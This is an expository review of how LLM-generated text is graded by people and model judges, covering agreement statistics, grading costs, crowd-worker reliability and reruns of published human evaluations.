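# Human Grading of LLM-Generated Text: Consistency, Cost, and Automated or Hybrid Alternatives

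## How text is graded, how agreement is measured, and what grading costs

Large language models (LLMs) write text on request, such as summaries, stories, answers to medical questions and draft contracts. People who build, buy or study these models usually assess the quality of the text by having a sample of outputs graded. The graders have mostly been people, who are slow and cost money, and two careful people often give the same output different grades. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have used another LLM to do some or all of the grading. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how consistent human grades are and what they cost.

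A program can check a sum or a multiple-choice answer against a key, so these outputs need no human grader. Open-ended text has no key, because many different texts can meet the same request well. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) gives the example of a document that allows several good summaries. For years researchers worked around this with automatic metrics. The best known, BLEU, dates from 2002 and measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text written by a person. A correct but unexpected wording therefore scores badly, and texts that fail in quite different ways can get the same score. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) made both criticisms and added that metric scores had repeatedly failed to track human judgments. The problem grew as models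 improved, and *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) reported that the surface features older metrics count often no longer separated one system from another.

### Graders and grading formats

Human graders are either crowd workers, who are paid per task on an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or experts in a relevant field such as writing, translation or medicine. Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, but quality control is hard. Experts can catch mistakes that lay readers would miss, but they also bring their own opinions. Van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence that expert judgments predict ordinary readers' reactions only to a limited extent. The better choice therefore depends on the audience. Ordinary readers may be the right graders for a chatbot meant for the general public, while grading a sentence in one scientific paper that cites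 another requires someone who can read both papers.

A model judge is an LLM that grades text, usually prompted with the text, a task description and an instruction to return a grade. In *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) searched 24,291 papers on text generation and found 19 that used a model judge in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. Of the papers that used one, 38.6% reported no human evaluation. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that models are often more internally consistent than human raters but may reproduce systematic biases, which is a reason to assess consistency and correctness separately.

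Either kind of grader can work in any of four common formats.

The **rating scale** is the most common grading method. The grader gives each text a number, often from 1 to 5, for overall quality or for one property such as fluency. In 2025, Schmidtová and colleagues detected such scales in 28.7% of papers with human evaluation, up from 13.8% in 2015. Scales are quick to use, but one grader may give a 3 to a text that another gives a 4. Papers also name and define the properties inconsistently. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 and found 204 names for the qualities being evaluated, which they reduced to 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" alone had 15 different meanings or combinations of meanings. Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria, so some graders presumably used their own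 definitions.

In a **pairwise comparison**, the grader picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie. Graders don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means, and Celikyilmaz and colleagues report that comparison produces higher agreement in some cases. However, a win doesn't show absolute quality, since both outputs may be poor. The number of pairs also grows quickly as texts are added, and eight texts make 28 pairs. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had five participants compare all 28. Three called the process tedious or exhausting, and some participants skimmed.

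**Error marking** asks the grader to highlight each faulty passage, often with a label for the type of fault. This shows what is wrong with the text as well as giving it a grade. Graders also have more to disagree about, because they must decide where each error begins and ends as well as whether there is one. Some of that disagreement comes from the format. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rewrite LLM answers until they were factually accurate, and recorded the edits. The rewriters found more invented facts than people who highlighted passages, and agreed with one another more.

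A **rubric** is a written list of criteria, such as "gives the maximum daily dose", that the grader marks as met or not met. It replaces one large judgment with several small ones that are easier to agree on. However, someone has to write the list, and strengths or faults missing from it will not affect the grade.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two graders give the same grade. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the graders haven't read the text, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly every item.

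Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise if each grader kept their own mix of grades but handed them out at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the graders agree less than they would by chance. Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. Here are two invented batches, one with an even mix of grades and one with mostly passes.

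| | Even batch | Lopsided batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 45 | 88 |
| Only grader A passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only grader B passes | 5 | 5 |
| Both graders fail | 45 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

Raw agreement is 90% in both batches. In the even batch, each grader passes half of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the lopsided batch, each grader passes 93%, so chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, and kappa is only 0.23.

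Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, though it's not obvious that kappa is wrong here. In the lopsided batch, at least one grader failed 12 answers, and the two graders agreed on only 2 of those. That is poor agreement if the purpose is to find bad answers, but if it is to estimate how many answers are acceptable, both graders arrive at 93%, and a kappa of 0.23 makes them look worse than they are. James points to an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is steadier when one grade dominates. For the lopsided batch it is 0.89. Because a reader's impression depends so heavily on which statistic is reported, researchers need to print the spread of grades next to it.

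Raw agreement and kappa also diverge in real studies. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, tested their own annotators before a large survey of papers. The annotators matched the lead authors' answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. They matched on only 69% of multiple-choice questions, yet kappa was 0.52, because chance agreement is less likely with more options. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three model judges were given identical prompts, and their kappas with one another averaged 0.118. Their raw agreement was high on one category, but mainly because the grades were so unbalanced.

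Kappa compares two graders and counts every disagreement equally. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts. With squared differences on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as 1, and one between 1 and 5 counts as 16. Alpha also works with any number of graders and with missing grades, which makes it useful for crowd work, where few graders grade every item.

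The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numerical scores. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between graders or random error. If one grader always scores a point higher than another, the "consistency" version of the ICC ignores the gap, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it as disagreement. An ordinary correlation also ignores the gap, so a high correlation does not show that two graders share a standard. Either version of the ICC can be calculated for a single grader or for the average of several. A single-grader ICC of 0.40 becomes 0.77 for the average of five graders, even though none of them grades any better.

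The usual labels for kappa values come from Landis and Koch in 1977: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Many researchers treat a kappa of 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement. For the ICC, James gives 0.75 as a common threshold. These cut-offs are conventions, and as the two batches show, the same graders' agreement can fall above or below a cut-off depending on what they grade.

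All of these statistics compare one grader with another. Measuring self-consistency, or how often a grader gives the same item the same grade again, requires graders to grade the same items twice. This adds cost, and few studies do it.

### Disagreement as error and as opinion

Low agreement can result from mistakes, as when graders get tired, misread instructions or click the wrong button, but graders may also disagree because they want different things from a text. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place grading tasks on a scale of subjectivity. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake. Classifying a picture can involve real ambiguity even under good guidelines. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on the grader's own experience and beliefs, and there Kraus and Kroll argue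 that researchers should keep and analyse the disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote.

They also retell a cautionary story about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television shows by violence using rules designed to produce high agreement. The rules did produce it, but they also put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fistfights. Graders who faithfully follow a bad rule will agree with one another, but their grades will be wrong.

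There is also evidence for the opposite worry, that tolerance for "differences of opinion" becomes an excuse for sloppy grading. In *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021) had two linguistics students rate 50 summaries on a five-point scale. The students agreed on overall quality 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.23. They then met, explained their ratings to each other and revised them where they could reach consensus. Agreement rose to 82% and kappa to 0.64. On a batch of machine-written summaries, kappa rose from just below zero to 0.72. One conversation should not have removed so many disagreements if they had been settled differences of taste. But Iskender and her colleagues warn that meetings meant to produce consensus push ratings together as a matter of course. The higher kappa measures agreement after negotiation, so it would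 be a mistake to expect it from two new graders who have never met.

A cleaner way to tell noise from different standards is to have the same people grade the same text again. If they repeat their own grades but still differ from each other, they hold different standards. Grades that change the second time are noisy, whether or not the graders also hold different standards. Averaging several graders reduces noise, but when their standards differ, the average may be a grade that none of them would give.

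### How rarely papers reported agreement

For most of the field's history, most papers did not report how well their graders agreed, so readers could not judge how consistent the grading was. Van der Lee and colleagues found that 12.5% of the papers with a human evaluation at two 2018 conferences reported agreement between graders. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite a separate review of 135 papers in which 18% included an agreement analysis, and Iskender and colleagues cite a 2021 count of 19% among 304 papers. Most of the values reported in the 2018 conference papers were between 0.3 and 0.5, which is usually labeled "fair" to "moderate". If researchers were more likely to report high agreement than low, typical agreement was lower than the published values.

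Those counts cover work up to about 2020, and reporting has since improved unevenly. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found that agreement values were still often missing, especially where people had graded model outputs. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, found the same gap in studies of hallucination, where a model invents facts. In the survey by Mei and colleagues, only around half of the papers included the guidelines given to graders, and hardly any reported a power analysis, which calculates how many grades a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

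### What grading costs

The wage bill for a round of grading is a product of four numbers:

cost = outputs × graders per output × minutes per grade × wage per minute

Grading time is the part of the cost that varies most. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates produced 10,800 grades by checking model answers against known correct ones. Each spent about six hours and received a $75 gift card, or about six seconds and two cents per grade. In *RAVEL* (2026), a study of LLM writing, 36 people with training in the subject earned $10 for every nine pieces they scored, or $1.11 per grade, about fifty times as much. Two graders scored each piece, which brought the cost to $2.22 per text, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71.

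The number of graders per output is the easiest part of the cost to change. Iskender and colleagues paid crowd workers €1.20 to rate one summary on nine qualities, which took about four minutes. At that rate, having 24 workers rate each of 50 summaries comes to €1,440. They concluded that eight to ten workers per summary gave results in line with those from a supervised laboratory, and using ten would have cost €600.

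The grading format also affects the cost. Popp and colleagues timed four formats on the same eight texts, with labor at €12 an hour, and estimated how many people each format would need to tell four language models apart.

| Format | Minutes per person | People needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Yes-or-no statements about quality | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Picking the best and worst of four | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
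| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

The timings are believable. The estimates of how many graders each format needs are less reliable, because only five people tried each format, and an estimate of how much graders vary is very unreliable with so few. The structure of the calculation still applies. A format that takes twice as long per person costs twice as much, but a format that gives noisier grades can cost ten times as much, because the study needs more people to detect the same difference.

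Paying less per grade can also make the grades worse. James reviews evidence that flat fees per item reward speed over care, and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which may even raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Using a model as the judge replaces the grader's wage with a computing fee, but it is unclear how noisy the model's grades are and whether they are consistently biased.

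### How disagreement multiplies the bill

A simple model relates grader error to agreement. It assumes that one output in each pairwise comparison really is better, and that every grader picks the wrong one with the same probability e, independently of other graders. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is A = (1 − e)² + e², which can be rewritten as 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)².

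Errors also move the observed win rate closer to 50%. A model that truly wins 50% + d of the time appears to win 50% + (1 − 2e)d. The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so errors multiply that number by 1/(1 − 2e)², which equals 1/(2A − 1). When each side wins about half the time, 2A − 1 is also Cohen's kappa, so the multiplier is one over kappa.

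If a new model truly beats an old one 52% of the time, a company that wants an 80% chance of detecting this with the conventional two-sided 5% test needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02², or 4,900, comparisons with perfect graders. If graders agree only 71% of the time, as the experts did in GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, that number grows by a factor of 1/0.42, or about 2.4, to about 11,700.

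| Agreement between graders | Implied error rate | Multiplier | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 1.0 | 4,900 |
| 0.90 | 5% | 1.25 | 6,100 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 1.7 | 8,200 |
| 0.71 | 18% | 2.4 | 11,700 |
| 0.60 | 28% | 5.0 | 24,500 |

At ten minutes per comparison and $60 an hour, grading costs $49,000 with perfect graders and $117,000 at 71% agreement. Few studies are nearly this large. The median study in van der Lee and colleagues' 2018 sample used 100 items. With 100 comparisons, the smallest true win rate a study can reliably detect is about 64% with perfect graders and about 72% at 71% agreement.

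If graders agree 71% of the time, having three people judge each pair and taking the majority cuts the error rate from 18% to 8%. The company then needs only 7,000 pairs, but it pays for 21,000 grades instead of the 11,700 it would need with one grader per pair. If new outputs are cheap, the money is better spent on grading more outputs once each. Using several graders makes sense when outputs are scarce or expensive, or when each item needs a reliable grade of its own.

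The multiplier depends on its assumptions, and the most important is that there is a right answer. That assumption doesn't hold if the company wants to know what share of users prefer the new model, because a person who prefers the old one has not made an error. Each vote is then a valid draw from the population, and 4,900 independent votes are enough however much the voters disagree.

Graders may also make the same mistakes. If they all favor longer text, agreement will be high and the multiplier will look small, but adding comparisons won't remove the bias. The same is true of drift, a gradual shift in the standard that a whole group applies.

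Unequal graders distort the figure in the other direction. A flawless grader and one who flips a coin agree half the time, which makes the multiplier infinite. Splitting the work evenly between them would actually require four times the noiseless number, and without the coin-flipper the noiseless number would be enough.

The assumption that errors are spread evenly probably fails most often because items differ in difficulty. Suppose graders always get 42% of the pairs right and can only guess on the rest, and the new model's lead is the same on both groups of pairs. Two graders still agree 71% of the time, but the observed lead shrinks to 42% of its true size, compared with 65% if errors were spread evenly. The company then needs about 27,800 comparisons instead of 11,700.

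## Crowd workers and teachers judging machine-written stories

Mistakes in grading stories are usually hard to detect because nobody knows the correct grade. In 2021, two groups of researchers avoided this problem by using texts they already knew something about. One group knew whether a person or a machine had written each text and asked readers to say which. The other had people rate stories by human authors and by a weak model, expecting any careful grader to score the human ones higher. Both groups hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the workers failed both tests under the usual working conditions.

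### Guessing who wrote a text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited 780 untrained readers and showed each of them five passages of a little over 100 words. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes. People wrote some, and the rest came from one of two OpenAI models, GPT-2 or the much larger GPT-3. Readers chose one of four answers, from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", and earned $1.25 for the set. The table shows how often they guessed correctly, where chance is 50%.

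| Genre | GPT-2, untrained readers | GPT-3, untrained readers | GPT-3, after practice on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 57% |
| News | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| All | 58% | 50% | 55% |

The readers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's passages from human ones, but their confidence did not drop. They chose one of the two "definitely" answers about half the time, regardless of which model was being tested. They also judged about two-thirds of the passages in the GPT-3 groups to be human-written, when only half were.

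Readers with chance accuracy may still be good judges of quality, because if GPT-3's passages were as good as the human ones, even a perfect judge couldn't have told them apart by quality. The readers' reasons are more worrying. Clark and her colleagues sorted the reasons in 150 answers and found that 47% concerned form, such as spelling and style, while 25% concerned content. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do, many of them out of date. Readers cited spelling mistakes, formality and clarity as evidence of both human and machine authorship. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was close to zero.

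The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 workers, all with GPT-3. Written advice to look for repetition and factual errors, and to ignore grammar, brought accuracy to 52%. Practice on three single passages, with answers and explanations, brought it to 55% and raised the pay to $1.75 per worker. Practice on three pairs of passages, each with one written by a human and one by a machine, brought it to 53% and cost $2.25 per worker. Only the practice on single passages gave a statistically significant gain, though not within any single genre. It also shifted workers' attention toward content, which doubled to 50% of the reasons they gave. Agreement stayed at 0.11 or below, and the group with the highest agreement had an accuracy of 50%.

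### Rating stories with and without a yardstick

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, studied how crowd workers rate the quality of stories. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story by a forum user, and had a version of GPT-2 trained on such stories write another for each prompt. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Three workers then rated each one from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, following the most common set-up in 45 papers the researchers had surveyed.

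Crowd workers rated the human stories on three different days, with the same entry requirements each time. Agreement on relevance (alpha) was 0.27, 0.02 and 0.26 on the three days, and average likability was 3.37, 3.73 and 3.42. The workers were different each day, so the swings may have more to do with who signed up than with the day. Another group rated the GPT-2 stories and gave them much the same scores as the human ones.

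| Graders | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers who saw both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers who rated the human stories first | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Many of GPT-2's stories went off topic almost at once, but a researcher who used only the third day's ratings would have concluded that it kept to the prompt as well as people did. The ratings were probably that high because workers who see only incoherent stories become lenient. They all shift in the same direction, so hiring more workers would not help. Showing each worker the GPT-2 and human stories for a prompt together did help, and it cost slightly less, at 35 cents for the pair instead of 20 cents for each story.

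Three English teachers also separated the two kinds of story clearly. They rated the 200 human stories and, a week later, the 200 GPT-2 stories, without being told that a machine had written the second set. Karpinska and colleagues concluded that researchers should use experts whenever possible. But a good part of the teachers' advantage may have come from practice and comparison, which crowd workers can be given too. The teachers had read 200 human stories before they saw a machine-written one, and they said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. Most of the crowd workers rated only one or two. The workers who saw human and machine stories side by side could compare them, and the gaps between their scores for the two kinds were roughly two-thirds as large as the teachers'.

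The teachers did not agree with one another much more than the workers did. On the human stories, their alpha was 0.14 for coherence and 0.25 for relevance, about the same as the workers' on their better days. It reached 0.54 only for the relevance of the GPT-2 stories, where the differences were large. The teachers' averages were still informative because random disagreement largely cancels out over 600 ratings.

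Two of the teachers later met to go over 60 of their worst disagreements. They first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted an earlier rating. After discussion they settled 80% of the disputes and attributed the rest to one being stricter than the other. These were the hardest cases, so teachers would probably change typical grades less often.

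### Rushed work and its price

Many of the workers could not have read the stories properly. Mechanical Turk's own timer overstates how long they spent, because workers open several tasks at once and the clock runs on all of them. Karpinska and colleagues therefore measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker had an official average of 360 seconds per story but a median of 13 seconds between submissions. When the researchers removed everyone whose median was under 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual runs. The teachers spent longer on GPT-2 stories than on human ones, averaging 87 seconds rather than 70, because they kept trying to work out what the author had meant, whereas the workers went faster on the GPT-2 stories.

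Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 from crowd workers (24 cents per rating) and $187.50 from the teachers, whom the researchers knew personally (31 cents). Three more teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, cost $262.50 (44 cents) and reached the same overall result. If 42% of the crowd ratings have to be thrown away, each usable one costs 41 cents, which is more than the first group of teachers charged and nearly as much as the second.

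### Screening the workers

Mechanical Turk lets clients screen out poor workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted, but clients rarely reject anything. Karpinska and her colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or more. When they required a 99% rate and 10,000 accepted tasks, 35% of the ratings still took less than their minimum time.

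A test works better, though few people pass it. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, started with 200 experienced workers. Each had to judge three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, and one of the documents contained an instruction to ignore the task and give particular answers. Sixty-two workers missed the instruction. Only 26 made at most one mistake, and 12 of them, or 6% of the original group, then finished a longer job of rating 40 summaries. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12 workers.

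On a new task, comparing the information in two summaries, the screened workers agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for unscreened workers. But when Zhang and colleagues compared a sample of 50 answers with expert judgments, the correlation was 0.03. The confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the sample was too small to show whether the screened workers agreed with the experts. It was large enough to show a positive correlation between GPT-4's scores and the experts', which was 0.83 with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96.

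### Readers who do recognize machine text

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that some people can tell machine text from human text almost perfectly, despite the poor results of 2021. The study used 300 nonfiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a first batch of 60, four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, labeled 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-written. They were guessing, like the readers in 2021, and were just as confident. Five people who often used language models to write or edit caught 93% of the machine articles in the same batch and mislabeled only about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong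 on one of the 300 articles.

Besides using chatbots heavily, four of the five had passed a screening. Ten experienced editors and writers took a short test of difficult articles and then judged the first batch, where they needed 90% to stay, and four remained. The fifth came from the original pilot. The results on the first batch are therefore good partly because of this selection. But the other 240 articles were new to all five, and their majority vote got only one wrong, even when the researchers had the model paraphrase its text or gave it a list of habits to avoid.

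Individual experts were less dependable than the group vote. One caught only 5 of the 30 plain o1-pro articles and none of the 30 disguised ones, after deciding that slang and contractions meant a human author. The vote worked because the others relied on different clues. It was also expensive, at about $2.82 per judgment, or $14 per article with five readers.

These results do not simply reverse those from 2021, because the articles were longer than the passages Clark and colleagues used, and the newer chat models' writing follows strong patterns. Almost two-thirds of GPT-4o's articles, for example, included someone called Emily or Sarah. In a small pilot with Reddit stories, the inexperienced readers caught 62.5% of the machine-written ones, but Russell and colleagues attributed many of the clues to the forum's swearing and capital letters.

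Recognizing machine text is also a different skill from judging its quality. The experts mentioned word choice in 53% of their explanations, and the word "crucial" can reveal that a model wrote an article without making the article noticeably worse. Other clues, such as dull ideas or overexplaining, do affect quality, so the two skills probably overlap. But Russell and her colleagues never asked the five experts to grade quality, so a separate study would be needed to show that people who are good at detecting machine text are also good at grading it.

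### Paid judgments of quality in 2025

In a larger study, *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) tested how crowd workers judge quality alone. The study covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from documents that a search engine has found. The researchers hired 34 freelancers to write answers from the same documents as GPT-4o. Workers on Prolific, a crowd platform aimed at researchers, then compared 1,352 pairs of answers. Five people judged each pair on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow, for a total of 47,320 judgments. This cost $3,673, including fees and pilot work, or about 8 cents per judgment.

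Agreement began at an average alpha of 0.19, as low as in the story ratings. It rose to 0.41 when the researchers dropped the roughly one quarter of workers whom a statistical program called MACE scored as least competent. It reached 0.48 when they also left out the fifth of pairs on which the workers mostly failed to reach a majority. Gienapp and colleagues consider the resulting labels reliable, but some of this increase follows automatically from what they removed. MACE has no answer key and estimates competence from the pattern of the grades, so it tends to remove people who disagree with the rest, and the excluded pairs were the ones with the most disagreement. However, three of the researchers judged 30 of the difficult pairs themselves and agreed hardly any better, which suggests that those answers were too similar to rank.

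The stronger result is that workers agreed less when they rated answers one at a time than when they judged them in pairs. When other workers rated a small set of the answers singly on a four-point scale, alpha was only 0.21 after the same MACE correction, about half the figure for pairs. This fits the result from showing workers the GPT-2 stories next to human ones.

The workers also preferred the machine's answers. On a scale from 1 to 6 for overall quality, GPT-4o averaged 4.2 and the freelancers 2.8. The freelancers were not a demanding comparison, since they earned $2.50 per answer and typically gave their own expertise on the topic the lowest possible score. Even so, the 2021 check on graders no longer works for strong models, because a grader who ranks the human text first is not necessarily the careful one. A grader who recognized every machine-written answer and marked it down would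 have disagreed with these workers most of the time.

GPT-4o also graded a subset of the pairs, at less than half a cent per judgment. Its alpha with the corrected crowd labels was at most 0.16 on every question. Gienapp and his colleagues treat this as a failure of the model, which assumes that the crowd was right. There is reason to suspect the model, since it was comparing its own answers with other people's. But in the small test by Zhang and colleagues, it was the models that matched the experts, so low agreement between a model and a crowd doesn't show which of them made the mistakes.

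### Crowd workers who use language models

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, clients who pay for human work may be getting some work done by a model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar for each medical abstract they summarized. They trained a program to recognize ChatGPT's summaries and ran it on the 46 summaries they received. It flagged 21 (46%), or 15 (33%) at a stricter setting. The sample was tiny, but the result has some support because the program flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

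Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found similar rates in a follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model for the same kind of summary. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% without restrictions and about 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model and also made copying difficult. Asking workers afterwards was a poor way to detect model use, since only 11 of the 31 who showed the most reliable signs of it admitted it.

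In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones with about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a model, based on copying and pasting and on what people admitted. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the suspected use, but 29% of the participants then gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

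All of these figures come from writing tasks and may not carry over to grading. Someone who only has to click on a number saves little time by consulting a chatbot, and can save more by clicking at random. There is a hint of this in the drone survey, where only 67% of the suspected model users got a simple multiple-choice question about the text right, compared with 91% of everyone else. All three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly, so apparently some people used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

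That makes it less useful to screen workers by their written explanations, a common safeguard. Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of their workers in 2021, largely for explanations that were vague, copied or off the point. A chatbot can now supply a plausible explanation for a grade that the worker never thought about. If workers also let a model choose the grade, a test of how well a model judge agrees with people partly measures how well models agree with each other.

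## Repeating an evaluation with other graders and on other days

Most researchers run a human evaluation only once, so nobody can tell how much the result would change with other graders or in another week. In 2021, crowd workers rated the same stories on three different days, and their average scores suggested that the result might change a good deal. ReproHum, a project funded by a British research council, tests this by having laboratories rerun published human evaluations.

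### How few studies anyone could repeat

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) described how the project searched for studies to rerun. They began with papers from 2018 to 2022 in two leading outlets for language research, then excluded papers that only discussed human evaluation, studies that needed specialists such as doctors, and studies whose graders would cost more than about $2,000.

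| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by keyword search | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable | 116 |
| Authors replied to an email | 45 |
| Authors sent enough to begin | 20 |
| All the main details known in the end | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable papers contained enough information for another team to repeat the work. In 59 of them it was unclear how many people had done the grading, and in 37 it was unclear what kind of people they were. Authors who replied often couldn't help, usually because they had left a graduate position and nobody had kept the files.

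The team picked six of the 20 experiments in the 15 remaining papers, examined the files closely, and found errors in five. Some authors had reported wrong figures, which made systems look better or worse than they were. Others had meant to shuffle the items but failed to, or had excluded workers for failing an attention check but kept the grades those workers had already given. In one case the authors had settled disagreements by choosing a preferred grader instead of averaging. These were among the best-documented studies in the sample, so the ones nobody could check are unlikely to be much better.

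Belz and colleagues therefore decided instead to correct and standardize each study first, then have two laboratories run it and compare the two new sets of results. This tests whether the corrected evaluation is repeatable, not whether the published result was right. Individual laboratories have still compared their results with the published ones where they could.

### Scoring a rerun

ReproHum's laboratories use a different measure for each kind of result. For a single number, such as an average rating, they calculate a coefficient of variation (CV*). This is the standard deviation divided by the mean, with a correction for small samples. With two values, CV* is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their mean, so identical results give 0. If 30% of graders preferred a system the first time and 39% the second time, CV* is 26.

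To compare a repeated evaluation with the original, researchers calculate the correlation between the old and new sets of numbers, such as the scores of several systems. They use kappa or alpha for labels on individual items, and they compare the written conclusions side by side.

CV* doesn't reflect the order of the systems, so it and the correlation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same rerun. If the new graders are stricter with every system, the scores fail to reproduce but the ranking stays the same.

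### A fluency evaluation rerun in 2024

*ReproHum #0927-03* (Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2024) repeated part of a 2021 study of DExperts, a method for steering a language model away from toxic text. In the original study, crowd workers read the start of a passage and two continuations, one by DExperts and one by a competing system, then chose the more fluent continuation or called the two equal. The repeat used the same 960 pairs and 96 new people. Three people judged each pair, and each comparison took them about 25 seconds.

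| Rival system | Preferred DExperts, 2021 | Preferred DExperts, 2024 | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 37% | 47% | 24 |
| GeDi | 36% | 45% | 22 |
| GPT-2 | 30% | 39% | 26 |
| DAPT | 26% | 42% | 47 |

(Dinkar and colleagues print CV* values of 0.09 and 0.08 for PPLM and GeDi. These look like slips, since the formula that produces their other two values gives 24 and 22.)

All four percentages rose by 9 to 16 points. The new graders chose "equal" less often, which left more votes for both systems in a pair. The order changed only at the bottom, where GPT-2 and DAPT swapped places, and the rank correlation was 0.8. Dinkar and colleagues count this as a failure to reproduce the result because the correlation was not statistically significant. But even a perfect match would have missed the usual 5% threshold in an exact two-sided test, since two unrelated rankings of four match exactly one time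 in 24 and are exactly reversed just as often. The scores were clearly not reproduced, but four systems are too few to tell whether the ranking was.

The number of graders mattered more. Agreement between graders was low, with an average alpha of 0.13. Dinkar and colleagues raised the number of graders from three to 20 for the two batches of 30 pairs with the highest agreement and the two with the lowest. Alpha rose from about −0.07 to 0.12 and 0.17 in the two worst batches and fell from about 0.34 to 0.13 and 0.23 in the two best, so most of the difference between them had been luck. Adding graders also reversed one finding, with DAPT going from less fluent than DExperts to more fluent.

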